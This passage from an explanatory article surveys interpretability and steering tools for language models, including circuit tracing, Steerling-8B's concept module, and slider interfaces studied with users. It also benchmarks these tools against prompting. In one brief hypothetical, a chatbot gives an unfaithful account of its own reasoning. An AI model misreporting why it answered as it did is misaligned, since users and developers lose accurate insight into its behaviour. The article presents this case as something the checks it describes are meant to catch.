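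An attribution graph uses features as its nodes instead. In circuit tracing, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, developers first train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that approximates the MLP blocks using a few active features. They then draw a graph from the input tokens through the features to the output. For the loan question, one path might run from "left school at fifteen" to "user has little education", then to "simple vocabulary" and the words "a little extra".

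*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) traced how the open model OLMo 2 7B processed the prompt "The capital of France is". Features for country-related terms and the use of articles were active in the early layers, and features for geographical knowledge in later ones. Across several prompts, switching off the traced features and paths changed the output more than switching off random ones. The traced parts therefore matter, but labels this broad would fit "The capital of Spain is" just as well, so they do not explain why the answer is Paris.

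An attribution graph also describes the transcoder more directly than it describes the model. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) point out that transcoders often reconstruct activations poorly and may not capture how the model computes its answer. Transcoders also take a lot of compute to train.

### A circuit for one prompt

Wu and Barez instead look for a circuit inside the original model that accounts for its answer to a single question. They make a corrupted copy of the question that lacks the key clue. For each edge, they then estimate how much the answer would change if that edge carried the signal from the corrupted copy. The circuit consists of the edges with the largest effects.

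For multiple-choice questions, they measure the lead L, which is the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones. The circuit's score is

NDF = 1 − min( |L(model) − L(circuit)| ÷ |L(model) − L(corrupted)|, 1 ).

Suppose the lead is 0.80 for the whole model, 0.20 on the corrupted question and 0.56 for the circuit. The circuit falls short of the whole model's lead by 0.24 out of a possible 0.60, so it scores 0.6. A circuit that overshoots also loses points. An older measure has no such limits, and it gave circuits for two marketing questions scores of 2.15 and −1.57, which are hard to interpret as shares.

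The small model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has 386,713 edges. Using a standard method for scoring edges, Wu and Barez needed about 200,000 of them to reach an average score of 0.6 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They attribute this to noise in the edge scores and to the method ignoring how edges work in combination. To address this, they wrote nine paraphrases of the question, built a circuit from each version and kept the circuit that worked best on the original. This approach reached the same score with 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the total.

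A score of 0.6 leaves 40% of the difference between the original and corrupted questions unexplained. The score also doesn't measure what the two versions have in common, such as a tendency to favour option A. In addition, 5,000 edges are far too many to read.

Picking the best of ten circuits also makes the result depend partly on luck. Wu and Barez offer preliminary evidence that the circuits share a common mechanism. For one prompt, 66 of the 500 edges appeared in every circuit they compared. But the other 434 varied, so two developers using different paraphrases could reach quite different explanations of the same answer.

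A more faithful circuit seems more useful for changing behaviour. Wu and Barez took 32 prompts on which the old model GPT-2 Small strongly favoured the stereotypical gender. For each prompt, they switched off the gender-related features they found in the best and worst of ten circuits. The average bias, initially 54 percentage points, fell by 6.3 points with the best circuits and 1.1 with the worst. Nearly nine-tenths of the bias remained even with the best circuits.

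These experiments all concern the choice of a single token. A chatbot's answer about loan interest has hundreds of tokens, and the decision to leave out the interest rate may not happen at any one of them.

### Learning which parts matter

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, train the importance scores directly. At each step of training they pick a random number k of parts to keep and give part i the weight

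αᵢ = σ(sᵢ + c),

where sᵢ is its learned score, σ again gives a number between 0 and 1, and c makes the weights add up to k. The part then outputs a blend, αᵢ times its normal value plus (1 − αᵢ) times its value on a contrasting prompt. Training raises the scores of parts that help preserve the original answer. Because k keeps changing, one training run gives a ranking from which a developer can cut circuits of any size, each nested inside the next like a Russian doll.

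The method leads a public benchmark for finding circuits with a score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The score measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer the circuits recover, averaged across circuit sizes, so circuits that matched the whole model at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means that many circuits favoured the right answer far more strongly than the model did, probably because they left out parts that favoured other answers. An explanation built on such a circuit would overstate how strongly the model favoured the right answer. Arora and colleagues acknowledge the flaw and add a measure that rewards small circuits for getting the answer right. On that measure, the usual version of their method beats or comes close to the best older method, depending on the kind of model part.

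They also found that the weaker methods' results differed from their own mainly for MLP blocks and much less for attention heads. Developers should therefore be especially careful with an explanation that relies on a single method's ranking of the MLP blocks.

The learned scores describe a whole dataset, so they can show which parts a model uses for subtraction in general, but not why it got one subtraction problem wrong. To study the loan chatbot this way, a developer would need many pairs of prompts, with a remark about schooling in only one prompt of each pair. Arora and colleagues suggest training another model to produce scores for individual prompts, but leave that for future work.

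The same technique can rank changes to a model's weights. Arora and colleagues compared an 8-billion-parameter chat model with its base model and traced most of the chat model's tendency to refuse certain requests to changes in about 1% of the weights. Undoing those changes barely affected its scores in mathematics and general knowledge. A developer can use this kind of result to find where training stored a behaviour, which helps with repairs but does not explain a particular answer.

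### Adding tools to a finished model

The simplest layered system puts several existing tools behind one interface. An early example is *LLMCheckup* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2024), which lets a user chat with an open model about its answers. The model itself translates each request into a command, such as scoring the input words, writing a rationale, producing an edited question that should get a different answer, or finding similar examples. After showing a rationale, the system might suggest looking at the word scores. Users can also choose how much expertise the tool descriptions assume.

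Wang and colleagues tested whether models could interpret 119 requests correctly. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, got 88% right. Current models would do much better, but LLMCheckup would still present the results of its tools without testing whether they describe the same cause. If the rationale mentions brevity but the word scores point to the remark about school, the user has to notice the mismatch and work out what it means. Wang and colleagues did not run a user study, so it is unclear how often users would do this.

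*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) argues that tools added after training have a deeper problem, because ordinary training rewards a model only for predicting text and does nothing to make it suit probes or edited prompts. SAEs trained from different random starting points can produce different features for the same model.

### Building the explanation into the model

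Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs built an 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, in response to this criticism. It is a diffusion language model, which starts with a block of masked tokens and fills them in, not necessarily from left to right. Its training uses masked text throughout, so a prompt with a masked word resembles the inputs it was trained on.

Just before the output, a concept module splits the activation into three parts:

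h = k + u + ε.

Here k is a weighted sum of directions for named concepts, u is the same for unnamed concepts that the model learned by itself, and ε is whatever remains. To get its probabilities, the model first gives every possible token a score called a logit. Since the logits depend linearly on h, the logit of token y is exactly

ℓ(y) = Σ φ(c, y) + ρ(y),

where φ(c, y) is the contribution of concept c and ρ(y) is the contribution of the remainder. If "low education" contributes 1.5 to the logit of the word "extra", removing that contribution lowers the logit by exactly 1.5.

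The model has 33,732 named concepts and about three times as many unnamed ones, but uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts for each token. To teach it the names, Madsen and colleagues used AI to label the topics, tone and other qualities of passages in a collection of about 1.5 trillion tokens.

They call a model inherently interpretable, for a particular kind of explanation, if its training produces five properties.

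| Property | Meaning | How it could fail in the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The concept is part of the computation that produces the output | A probe detects low education, but the model does not use it |
| Agreement | The explanation predicts the effect of a change to within a set tolerance | The explanation predicts a large effect, and the change has a small one |
| Validity | Training covered the kind of change used in the test | The model responds oddly because it has never seen such an edit |
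| Interpretation | The description matches what the concept encodes | "Low education" also encodes youth |
| Coverage | The concepts account for at least a set share of the prediction | Most of the effect is in the remainder |

Steerling-8B also provides input attributions, which measure how much a token's logit drops when a mask replaces part of the prompt. Madsen and colleagues estimate this drop from the model's gradients along a path of blends between the mask and the original text. The model was trained on masks but not on those blends, so the estimate is less well justified than actually masking the text.

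For training-data attribution, the system searches about 11 billion passages for those most similar to the response. A match may show a user where an idea could have come from, but Madsen and colleagues do not claim that the matched passage caused the response. The search uses a separate model's index, with a small trained network translating between that model and Steerling-8B, so similarity in the index may differ from similarity inside Steerling-8B.

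The exact arithmetic covers only the last step, from concepts to logits. The network layers that determine which concepts activate are as opaque as in other models. Steerling-8B could therefore show exactly how much "low education" contributed to a word's logit, but not why it classed the user that way.

Concepts account for 89% of the total size of the contributions in the chat version. That figure includes unnamed concepts, so the share that a user could read may be much smaller. The named and unnamed concepts also became harder to separate during chat training, as a measure of their overlap rose from 1.5 to 2.9.

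To test the names, Madsen and colleagues showed nine people the words most closely associated with each of 100 concepts. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and were incoherent in 17%. In a blind comparison of 34 concepts, people rated the fit of the AI-written names 3.98 out of 5 and that of names written by other participants 3.50. These ratings show that the names suit the labelled text, but not that they describe what the model learned. To check this, an AI judge compared each name with the tokens its concept promotes and gave an average rating of 3.8 out of 5.

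The loss in performance from making the model interpretable is hard to isolate. Before chat training, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size averaged 57.8%. The chat version averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, while five comparable models averaged 45.4%. The other models used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation, so interpretability does not explain the whole gap. In a fairer test, Madsen and colleagues trained much smaller models with and without the concept module on the same data. They report that the module caused a small reduction in performance, which did not grow as they increased the computation about a thousandfold. But the module made up most of the parameters in the smallest models, which distorts the comparison, and they did not train an 8-billion-parameter model without it.

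A builder who needs the abilities of a current leading model has to add explanation tools to a model that has already been trained. Steerling-8B is more attractive for a narrow task where the builder would accept a less capable model to get a record of the concepts behind each word. Either way, the builder has to check that a phrase in the prompt affects the answer through the concept the explanation names.

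### Checking that the levels agree

The check compares what happens after a change to the prompt with what happens after a change inside the model:

1. Choose one yes-or-no test of the behaviour and use it throughout. Here, an answer counts as simple if it leaves out the interest rate.
2. Write down what the explanation predicts. If the remark about school works entirely through the education feature, suppressing the feature should have about the same effect as deleting the remark.
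3. Make each change separately and generate many responses.
4. Repeat with an irrelevant phrase and an unrelated feature, to see how much any edit disturbs the model.
5. Account for any large difference before combining the levels.

Suppose 80% of the answers are simple to begin with. Deleting the remark cuts this to 30%, but suppressing the "low education" feature cuts it only to 75%. If the explanation were right, suppressing the feature would have caused a drop of about 50 percentage points. The drop was 5 points, so the feature on its own accounts for about a tenth of the effect. With 200 responses per condition, the margin of error on each drop is about 8 points, so the feature may have no effect at all, but chance cannot explain the gap between 75% and 30%.

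Several things could, and more than one may be true.

| Possible reason | Next test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The suppression failed, perhaps because later network layers rebuilt the concept | Look for the concept with a separate probe, then suppress it at more tokens and network layers | The probe still detects it, and wider suppression produces fewer simple answers |
| Other features carry the same information | Find the features that weaken most without the remark and suppress them together | Simple answers fall to nearly 30% |
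| The model inferred something else, such as youth | Compare "I'm fifteen" with "I'm fifty and left school early" | Simple answers are common only with "I'm fifteen" |
| The label is wrong, and the feature detects any mention of leaving school | Try "My grandfather left school at fifteen" | The feature is just as strong |
| The model copied the remark's plain style | Use "My formal education concluded at fifteen" | Simple answers become rare while the feature stays strong |
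| Any personal remark has this effect | Replace it with "I live near the station" | About 80% of answers are still simple |
| Suppression causes damage that hides its benefit | Suppress the feature in a prompt without the remark | Simple answers rise above 30% |

Tests that only reword the prompt are the easiest to run, so it makes sense to start with them. Suppose they point to several assumptions about the user's background. The developer then suppresses the features for low education, youth and low income together, and the share of simple answers falls to 35%. Suppressing three unrelated features of similar strength leaves it at 79%. Together, the three background features explain most of the effect, even though each may do little by itself, as with the repeated sentences about school.

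The developer can also check the verbal level by asking the chatbot whether it would have included the interest rate without the remark. In this example, the chatbot includes the rate in 20% of its answers when the remark is present and in 70% when it is absent, so "no, I was only keeping it short" would be a poor explanation.

Steerling-8B would need this check too. Its arithmetic gives a concept's effect on the next token's logit, but each new token changes the context for the rest of the answer. The remark could also affect the answer through unnamed concepts or the remainder.

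Agreement between the levels is good evidence but can mislead. If suppressing the feature had cut simple answers to 32%, the feature would clearly matter, but its label could still be wrong. If the same language model labelled the feature and wrote the verbal explanation, it could make the same mistake in both.

### What to show first

Eidt and Feldhus tested whether people without much experience could read several kinds of analysis in one web application. Their system, ELIA, has separate pages for the influence of input words, the kind of task the prompt resembles, and the circuit graph. A second AI model receives an image of each chart and some of its data, then explains it in plain language.

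Eighteen undergraduate computer science students, most of them novices or intermediate users of language models, spent about an hour with it. They rated each page for clarity, ease of use and plausibility, answered three multiple-choice questions per page and gave interviews. Novices got 95% of the questions right, intermediate users 98% and experts 100%. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the AI-written explanations helped close the gap between novices and experts.

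The study gives only weak support for that conclusion. Nobody used the charts without the explanations, so the high scores may only mean that the questions were easy. Almost everyone got near full marks, which would have made a difference between the groups hard to detect. Participants also often relied on the person running the session for context. The study tested only comprehension, and nobody had to predict the model's answer to a new prompt, repair a prompt, correct the model or decide whether to trust it.

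The ratings and interviews are more useful to a designer. Students rated the page on input words lowest and found its heatmap confusing. The full circuit graph overwhelmed some of them, but they praised a view of a small part of it. They asked for summaries, short on-screen notes and detail that adapts to the user.

ELIA also checks its written explanations against the data behind the charts. The check confirmed 96% of the claims about circuits and 89% of those about input words. This catches misread charts, but not charts that misrepresent the model. For vaguer claims, the model that wrote the explanation also judges whether it is plausible.

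Neither Eidt and Feldhus nor Wang and colleagues compared orders of presentation, so what to show first is a matter of judgement. A sensible choice is the best-supported finding that the user can act on. For the loan question, that might be "This answer leaves out the interest rate. Your remark about leaving school made that more likely", with a button for a fuller answer. A user who asks for evidence could then see the fall from 80% to 30%, and a developer could open the features and the graph.

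Some findings from deeper levels should appear early in the explanation. If the tests confirm that the chatbot assumed the user had little education, that assumption belongs near the top, because the user may want to correct it. If suppressing the feature changed little, the interface should show that result wherever it mentions the feature, so that users don't have to open the graph to learn that the explanation is incomplete.

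## Letting users adjust the model's internal features

An interface that shows a user the "low education" feature can also put a slider beside it. When the user moves the slider, the software reruns the model with the feature weaker or stronger, and the user compares the two answers. Researchers adjust features this way, which is called steering, to test their own explanations. A slider lets users test the explanations they receive too, and perhaps get a better answer.

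### What the slider does

Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, describe a simple version in SemanticLens, a web tool for examining image models. If a feature has strength a and the slider is at m, which can be anywhere from −1 to 1, the new strength is

a′ = a(1 + m).

In one of their examples, an image model labels a photo "nurse" rather than "doctor", and the feature for "woman" has a strength of 3.3. A slider value of −1 switches the feature off, −0.5 halves its strength to 1.65, 0 leaves it unchanged, and 1 doubles it to 6.6. An SAE treats an activation as a sum of features, so the slider in effect adds m × a × d to the activation, where m is the slider value, a is the feature's strength and d is its direction. The rest of the activation stays the same.

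This rule limits how much harm a user can do, because the change is never larger than what the feature already contributes. A feature with a strength of zero also stays at zero wherever the slider is, so the user can't introduce a concept that is absent. Other tools add a fixed amount of a direction or set a feature to a chosen strength. They can introduce new concepts, but can also push the activation much further from anything the model normally computes.

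SemanticLens helps users choose a feature by ranking them on

R = a × ∂y/∂a,

where y is the model's score for a label and ∂y/∂a is how fast that score changes as the feature gets stronger. R estimates how far the score would fall if the feature were switched off, assuming that the rate stays constant. Moving the slider to −1 shows what actually happens.

The user looks at the model's prediction, then reviews the ranked features, each with a short description and example images. The user then guesses which feature caused the error and tests the guess with the slider. Labarta and colleagues demonstrate this on a model that classifies skin lesions. It misclassified a melanoma when the word "regular" appeared across the picture. The highest-ranked feature responded to text, and switching it off restored the correct label.

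### Eight practitioners and two faults

In an interview study published in April 2026, Labarta and colleagues watched eight machine learning researchers and engineers use the tool for about 40 minutes each. Only one had used steering before. The participants debugged two versions of CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches different pieces of text. In the first task, words written on a picture led the model to the wrong label. In the second, replacing a man with a woman shifted the predicted job toward a lower-status one.

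For each task, participants first explored the ranked features without sliders until they began to form an explanation or stopped making progress. The researchers then switched the sliders on.

| Outcome | Text on the picture | Gender and jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the fault | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Identified the feature responsible | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Corrected the prediction | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
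| Average number of attempts | 2.1 | 1.5 |

The paper's results table lists an average of 1.3 attempts for the second task, but its rows average 1.5, the figure given in the text.

Everyone corrected both faults, including one participant who had recognised neither the first fault nor the feature behind it. This person tried different sliders and got the right label on the fourth attempt. Three of the 16 corrections came from people who had not identified the responsible feature, so a successful correction is weak evidence that the user understood the fault. Participants were also helped by seeing the true label beside each picture, which let them know when to stop, whereas someone asking a chatbot about loan interest has no such label.

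The sliders changed how participants investigated the model. Without them, all eight looked for associations between features and predictions. With them, all eight completed at least one test of cause and effect, and six stated what they expected before moving a slider. Five pointed out limits to their conclusions without being asked, such as the possibility that changing one feature also affects others.

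Their reasons for trusting the explanations also changed. Before they had the sliders, two participants expressed strong trust because the explanations seemed plausible and consistent. Afterwards, six based their trust on how the model had responded to their changes. This is a better reason, but the study included no misleading explanations, so it can't show whether sliders help people reject them.

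Seven participants tried switching off features they suspected of causing the wrong prediction, and two strengthened features for the answer they wanted. One of those two first weakened the text features and then boosted "banana", which lowered "zebra" from 72% to 11% and raised "banana" to 80%. Boosting the right answer is less informative than removing a suspected cause, because it can outweigh the effect of the text without showing that the text caused the error. Labarta and colleagues think their design may have encouraged people to switch features off, since it ranks features by their contribution to the wrong prediction.

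Only one participant understood that the slider multiplied a feature's strength. Four thought it adjusted the model's weights, and another thought it fine-tuned the model. People with either belief could easily assume that their correction would last, but it applied only to a single run. A builder could fix much of this by labelling the ends of the slider "off" and "double" and adding "for this answer only". Half of the participants also found the feature descriptions confusing, while seven valued the example images.

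Because every participant completed the task, the study can't show which tool or strategy works better. Both faults were easy to see. Participants could read the misleading words on the picture and notice that a woman had replaced a man, so they could guess the cause without looking inside the model. One participant asked for a case that people "genuinely could not figure out on their own". It is unclear how they would have done with a fault that leaves no visible trace, such as a reliance on texture.

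The tasks and the two phases always came in the same order, so the drop from 2.1 to 1.5 attempts may reflect practice. Most participants also found the second task easier. Five needed fewer attempts the second time, but two needed more. Practice may also explain part of the shift toward testing causes, because participants always studied the features before they got the sliders. The study did not compare the sliders with a simpler remedy, such as cropping the words out of the picture.

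### Correcting a chatbot's estimate of its user

Chatbot users tried a similar control in 2024, using Chen and colleagues' dashboard, which showed the chatbot's estimates of their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Each estimate had a confidence percentage, which users could pin at 100% or 0% before having the chatbot rewrite its answer. The software then added a fixed multiple of the relevant direction to the activations at ten network layers, so unlike the SemanticLens slider, it could introduce an estimate that the model had not made.

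The 19 participants asked for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. They used an ordinary chatbot for one task, a dashboard without controls for another, and the full dashboard for the third. After six turns of conversation, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. The researchers did not ask participants about their socioeconomic status, so could not check that estimate.

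Some participants used the controls to correct mistakes. The chatbot kept suggesting dresses to one man because it had estimated that he was a woman. Although the estimate was wrong, it correctly explained the suggestions, so he could use it to fix them. He would have been happy with stereotypical advice for men, so removing all effects of gender from the answers would not have suited him.

Many also changed correct estimates to see what the chatbot would tell other people. Nearly half of the participants found biased answers this way. One had asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, and the chatbot planned eight days after he lowered its estimate of his socioeconomic status. Three participants got more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. One woman said it made her sad that "the settings to get a better answer didn't actually match my profile".

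These discoveries are the study's strongest result. The researchers had not anticipated the shortened holiday, and a user who saw only one answer would have had little reason to suspect it. The controls made the comparison easy enough for people to try it out of curiosity.

The rest of the evidence is ratings and comments. Participants wanted to use the controls (6.0 out of 7 on average), and ten said their trust depended on whether the estimates were accurate. Chen and colleagues did not score whether the corrected answers were better, or test whether typing "I'm a man" would have worked as well as pressing the button. Some participants preferred the button to a longer prompt, but its convenience would matter less if the button were less effective.

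### Steering compared with instructions and fine-tuning

*AxBench* is the best-known test of whether steering works as well as simpler methods. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, took 500 concepts for each of four network layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. They asked each method to work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into the model's answers to unrelated requests. A judge model then rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (C), followed the original instruction (I) and read as fluent text (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

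score = 3 ÷ (1/C + 1/I + 1/F).

An answer with ratings of 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5. If any rating is 0, the answer scores 0, so a method can't succeed by repeating "Golden Gate Bridge" and ignoring the question.

Wu and colleagues also tested how well most of the methods detect a concept in text. They measured the chance that a method gives a higher score to a passage with the concept than to one without it. Guessing would get 0.5, and a perfect method would get 1.

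| Method | How it works | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Another model writes an instruction to include the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Fine-tunes a small edit to the activations | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Fine-tunes a small set of extra weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | Subtracts average activations without the concept from those with it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
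| SAE feature | Uses the feature whose label names the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with examples | Uses the feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | Uses the direction of a trained classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting scored highest, by a wider margin on the larger model. The SAE features that a tool might offer as sliders scored less than a fifth as much as prompting. This weakens the case for building such a tool, since a user can type an instruction without any access to the network.

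Researchers have since narrowed the gap between steering and prompting. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) examines why prompting works better by comparing the activations a model computes for the same response with and without an instruction in the prompt. The instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. Most steering methods apply the same strength at every token, which may be too much for some tokens and too little for others.

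They therefore trained a method that chooses its strength token by token:

h → h + α × λ(h) × z, with λ(h) = max(0, w · h + b).

Here h is the activation, z is the direction to steer in, and α is the overall strength, which a user could control. The learned numbers w and b determine how hard to push at each token. The method learns to reproduce the effect of a successful instruction. It beat earlier steering methods on three benchmarks, and its best versions compared favourably with prompting on AxBench. But it must be trained separately for each concept, on examples where prompting already works. A developer could use it to build a few reliable controls, but it does not turn the thousands of features in an existing SAE into good controls.

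AxBench also tests a different task from the one most SemanticLens users performed. It scores methods on adding a concept to an answer, whereas someone who objects to the "low education" estimate wants to remove one. An instruction such as "don't assume anything about my education" might work better or worse than switching off the feature, and we can't tell which from the AxBench scores.

The choice of concepts also affects the results. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticises AxBench for taking its concepts from SAE features, which are often very narrow, and for sampling its test requests rather than designing them for each concept. Wu and colleagues themselves say that the automatic labels tend to describe individual words and miss broader ideas, which partly explains the poor SAE scores.

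For now, a sensible design for the loan chatbot would read the model's estimate of the user from its activations and correct that estimate with written instructions. The dashboard could show "low education" and, if the user rejects it, add "the user is comfortable with technical detail" to the model's instructions. Before choosing between this and a slider, the builder should test both on the same questions and count how often the answers include the interest rate.

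### Whether a readable feature is a good control

The AxBench results suggest that a feature with a clear label may not make a good slider. Linear probes were among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. Using labelled examples to choose SAE features raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered their steering score.

Chen and colleagues saw a milder version of the same problem in 2024. They trained one set of probes to read the model's estimates and another set, on activations from a different token, to change them. For education, the reading probe was slightly more accurate than the steering probe (96% compared with 93%). But in the steering test, GPT-4 could tell the answers apart for only 87% of the 30 questions with the reading probe, compared with 100% with the steering probe. The pattern was the same for all four attributes.

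The direction a probe uses to detect a concept can have side effects when a user steers along it. Suppose an activation has just two numbers. The first is the strength of the education estimate plus the strength of an unrelated concept, such as formality, and the second is the strength of formality alone. Subtracting the second number from the first isolates the education estimate, so the probe's direction is (1, −1). But the model represents a higher education estimate by raising only the first number. A user who steers along (1, −1) also lowers the second number, which makes the text less formal.

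Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested the assumption. They trained 90 SAEs, using five designs and six degrees of sparsity on each of three small models. To measure how readable an SAE was, they had a language model describe its features and predict which new passages would activate them. They measured steering with the AxBench score, then compared how the SAEs ranked on the two measures.

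The study compared the SAEs' readability and steering performance using Kendall's rank correlation, which is based on how often the more readable SAE in a pair also steers better. The correlation is 1 if this is true of every pair, 0 if it is true of half, and −1 if it is true of none. Across 4,005 pairs, it was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the more readable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs.

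Readability therefore helps only a little in choosing an SAE. The correlation was strongest (0.54) among SAEs with about 50 active features per token. It was slightly negative among those with 520 or more, though these groups were small enough that this could be due to chance. All these figures compare whole SAEs by their average scores, so a user can learn little from them about whether the feature behind a particular slider works.

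Wang and colleagues then looked for a better way to pick features. They strengthened each one and measured how much the probabilities of the most likely next tokens changed. Features that caused a large change made better controls:

| Model | All sampled features | Best earlier selection method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
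| Gemma-2-9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

Even the best of these scores is far below what prompting achieved on AxBench, although the two studies used different concepts. Wang and colleagues also report that the link between readability and steering disappears after selection, with a correlation of −0.07. But that figure compares readability with each SAE's percentage improvement, not with its final score. An SAE that started with a low score has more room to improve, so the result does not show that readability is irrelevant among the features that steer well.

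Newer evidence is more favourable to readable features, provided someone has checked the labels. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled SAE features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts. They matched a feature to a tag such as "baseball" if the feature was active in posts with that tag and seldom elsewhere. They dropped rare tags and features that had little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches from each site.

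At several of the sites, the resulting features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting. The gap with prompting mostly closed on the rating for including the concept. Dropping the test of a feature's effect on the output made only a modest difference, so the labels themselves seem to have identified features that worked.

The comparison with AxBench is not quite fair, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches for common topics, whereas Wu and colleagues sampled 500 concepts for each network layer. Prompting also did better with the new labels, perhaps because "baseball" is easier to follow than a long automatic description. Still, bad labels, rather than bad features, probably caused part of the problem that AxBench exposed. A builder can offer a small set of tested sliders with much more confidence than the full list.

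*ConceptViz* lets users do such checks by hand. A user types a concept, finds features that seem to match, sees which words activate them and then steers the model to see what changes. In one demonstration, an expert examined a feature labelled "references to plants and plant-related topics". The feature also responded strongly to "plant" meaning a factory, which the label did not mention. Strengthening the feature made a story about a garden mention more plants, and suppressing it moved the story toward scenery and feelings.

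*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested the tool on 12 computer science students who had all taken part in language model research. The students looked for a feature related to negative emotions and then explored a topic of their own. On average, they rated the steering view 4.58 out of 5 for letting them observe a feature's effects, and their willingness to use the system again 4.67. The study measured how useful and usable the students found the tool, but did not compare it with another tool or score whether they understood the features correctly.

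### Side effects

Steering can change more than the user intended, and some of these changes are hard to notice. While testing their dashboard, Chen and colleagues asked the chatbot about transport to Hawaii, and it suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said no direct flights were available. A user who only wanted cheaper suggestions would have received false information in a fluent answer.

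The largest study of how people perceive steering is about emotional tone. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, built a direction for each of six emotions from differences in average activations. They added each direction to a version of Llama 3 at strengths from 0 to 0.35. Then 190 people rated the resulting texts from 0 to 7 on the intensity of every emotion and on how easy the text was to understand.

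| Target emotion | Rating without steering | Rating at full strength |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 |

Steering worked for five of the six emotions. Joy peaked at 4.63 just before full strength and then fell. The texts stayed clear up to a strength of about 0.15 but were harder to understand above that, especially for disgust and surprise. A slider for tone would therefore need a different safe range for each emotion.

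The effects also spread to related emotions. When the researchers steered toward anger, people noticed more disgust and sadness too. An automatic classifier mostly missed this, as its scores for the other emotions stayed flat or fell. It agreed well with people about the target emotion, so a developer who checked only the target would not have seen the spread. The study measured what readers perceived when they had no control over the steering, and it did not test whether a change of tone helped them do anything.

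AxBench also shows that, for every method with an adjustable strength, stronger steering made the model follow the original instruction less well. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in products than in research, where it can confirm what a feature does.

An average score can hide this damage. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reanalysed AxBench with a minimum rating for fluency and for following instructions. When the minimum rose above 1.2 out of 2, scores fell sharply, with the largest drops for the strongest steering methods. At the strictest settings, few concepts met the minimum for every method, so comparisons became unreliable.

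Even that stricter test covers only two kinds of damage. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) points out this limit and lists other kinds that separate studies have found, including lost capabilities and effects that vary from one prompt to the next. The Hawaii answer would probably have passed both AxBench checks, since it was fluent and addressed the question. For the loan chatbot, the builder should also check that the steered answers give the right rate and total cost. It would also be useful to check whether the chatbot can still give a simple explanation when asked for one.

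### From one corrected answer to a corrected model

A correction that works on one example may fail on another or cause new errors elsewhere. Three of the eight SemanticLens participants raised this concern, and the one with previous experience said that a steering direction "must generalize across different datasets". Another asked for a score showing how a local correction affects the whole model, so that users could decide whether to make it.

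Suppose a developer wants to switch off CLIP's text feature permanently and tests the change on 1,000 pictures, 50 of which have misleading words on them. These numbers are invented.

| Pictures | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 50 with misleading words | 10 | 45 |
| 950 others | 900 | 850 |
| All 1,000 | 910 | 895 |

The change corrects the model's answers on 35 of the pictures it was meant for, but makes the model worse overall. The model now makes more mistakes on shop signs and bottle labels, where it should read the words. Someone who saw only one answer change from "zebra" back to "banana" would have missed this. Switching off the feature for "woman" carries a similar risk. That feature ranked among the most influential in both SemanticLens tasks, and switching it off everywhere might reduce the bias about jobs but make the model worse at recognising women in photographs.

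The developer could limit the change to cases where it helps, for example by switching off the text feature only when a separate check finds words that don't belong to the scene. The check has to be reliable, and the developer has to maintain every such rule. If no rule works well enough, the developer could retrain the model instead.

An individual user may not need anything so ambitious. Someone who wants the total cost of a loan needs only that one answer to be right, so a setting that lasts for the conversation might be enough. But the work of correcting the chatbot then falls on the people it misjudges. Averaged over all turns, the dashboard's estimates were right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. With only 8 men and 11 women, the gap could be partly chance, but if it is real, women would have to use the controls more often to get the same service, and those who never open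 the dashboard would keep getting worse answers.

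## Turning users' reactions into lasting improvements

When a user corrects the chatbot's estimate of their education, the correction doesn't carry over to the next user. To make it last, the developer has to record it, turn it into training data and retrain the model. Some information is lost at each step, and how much is lost depends first on what the interface lets the user express.

### From a reaction to a training example

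Suppose the person who asked about loan interest is unhappy with the simplified answer. They could react in several ways.

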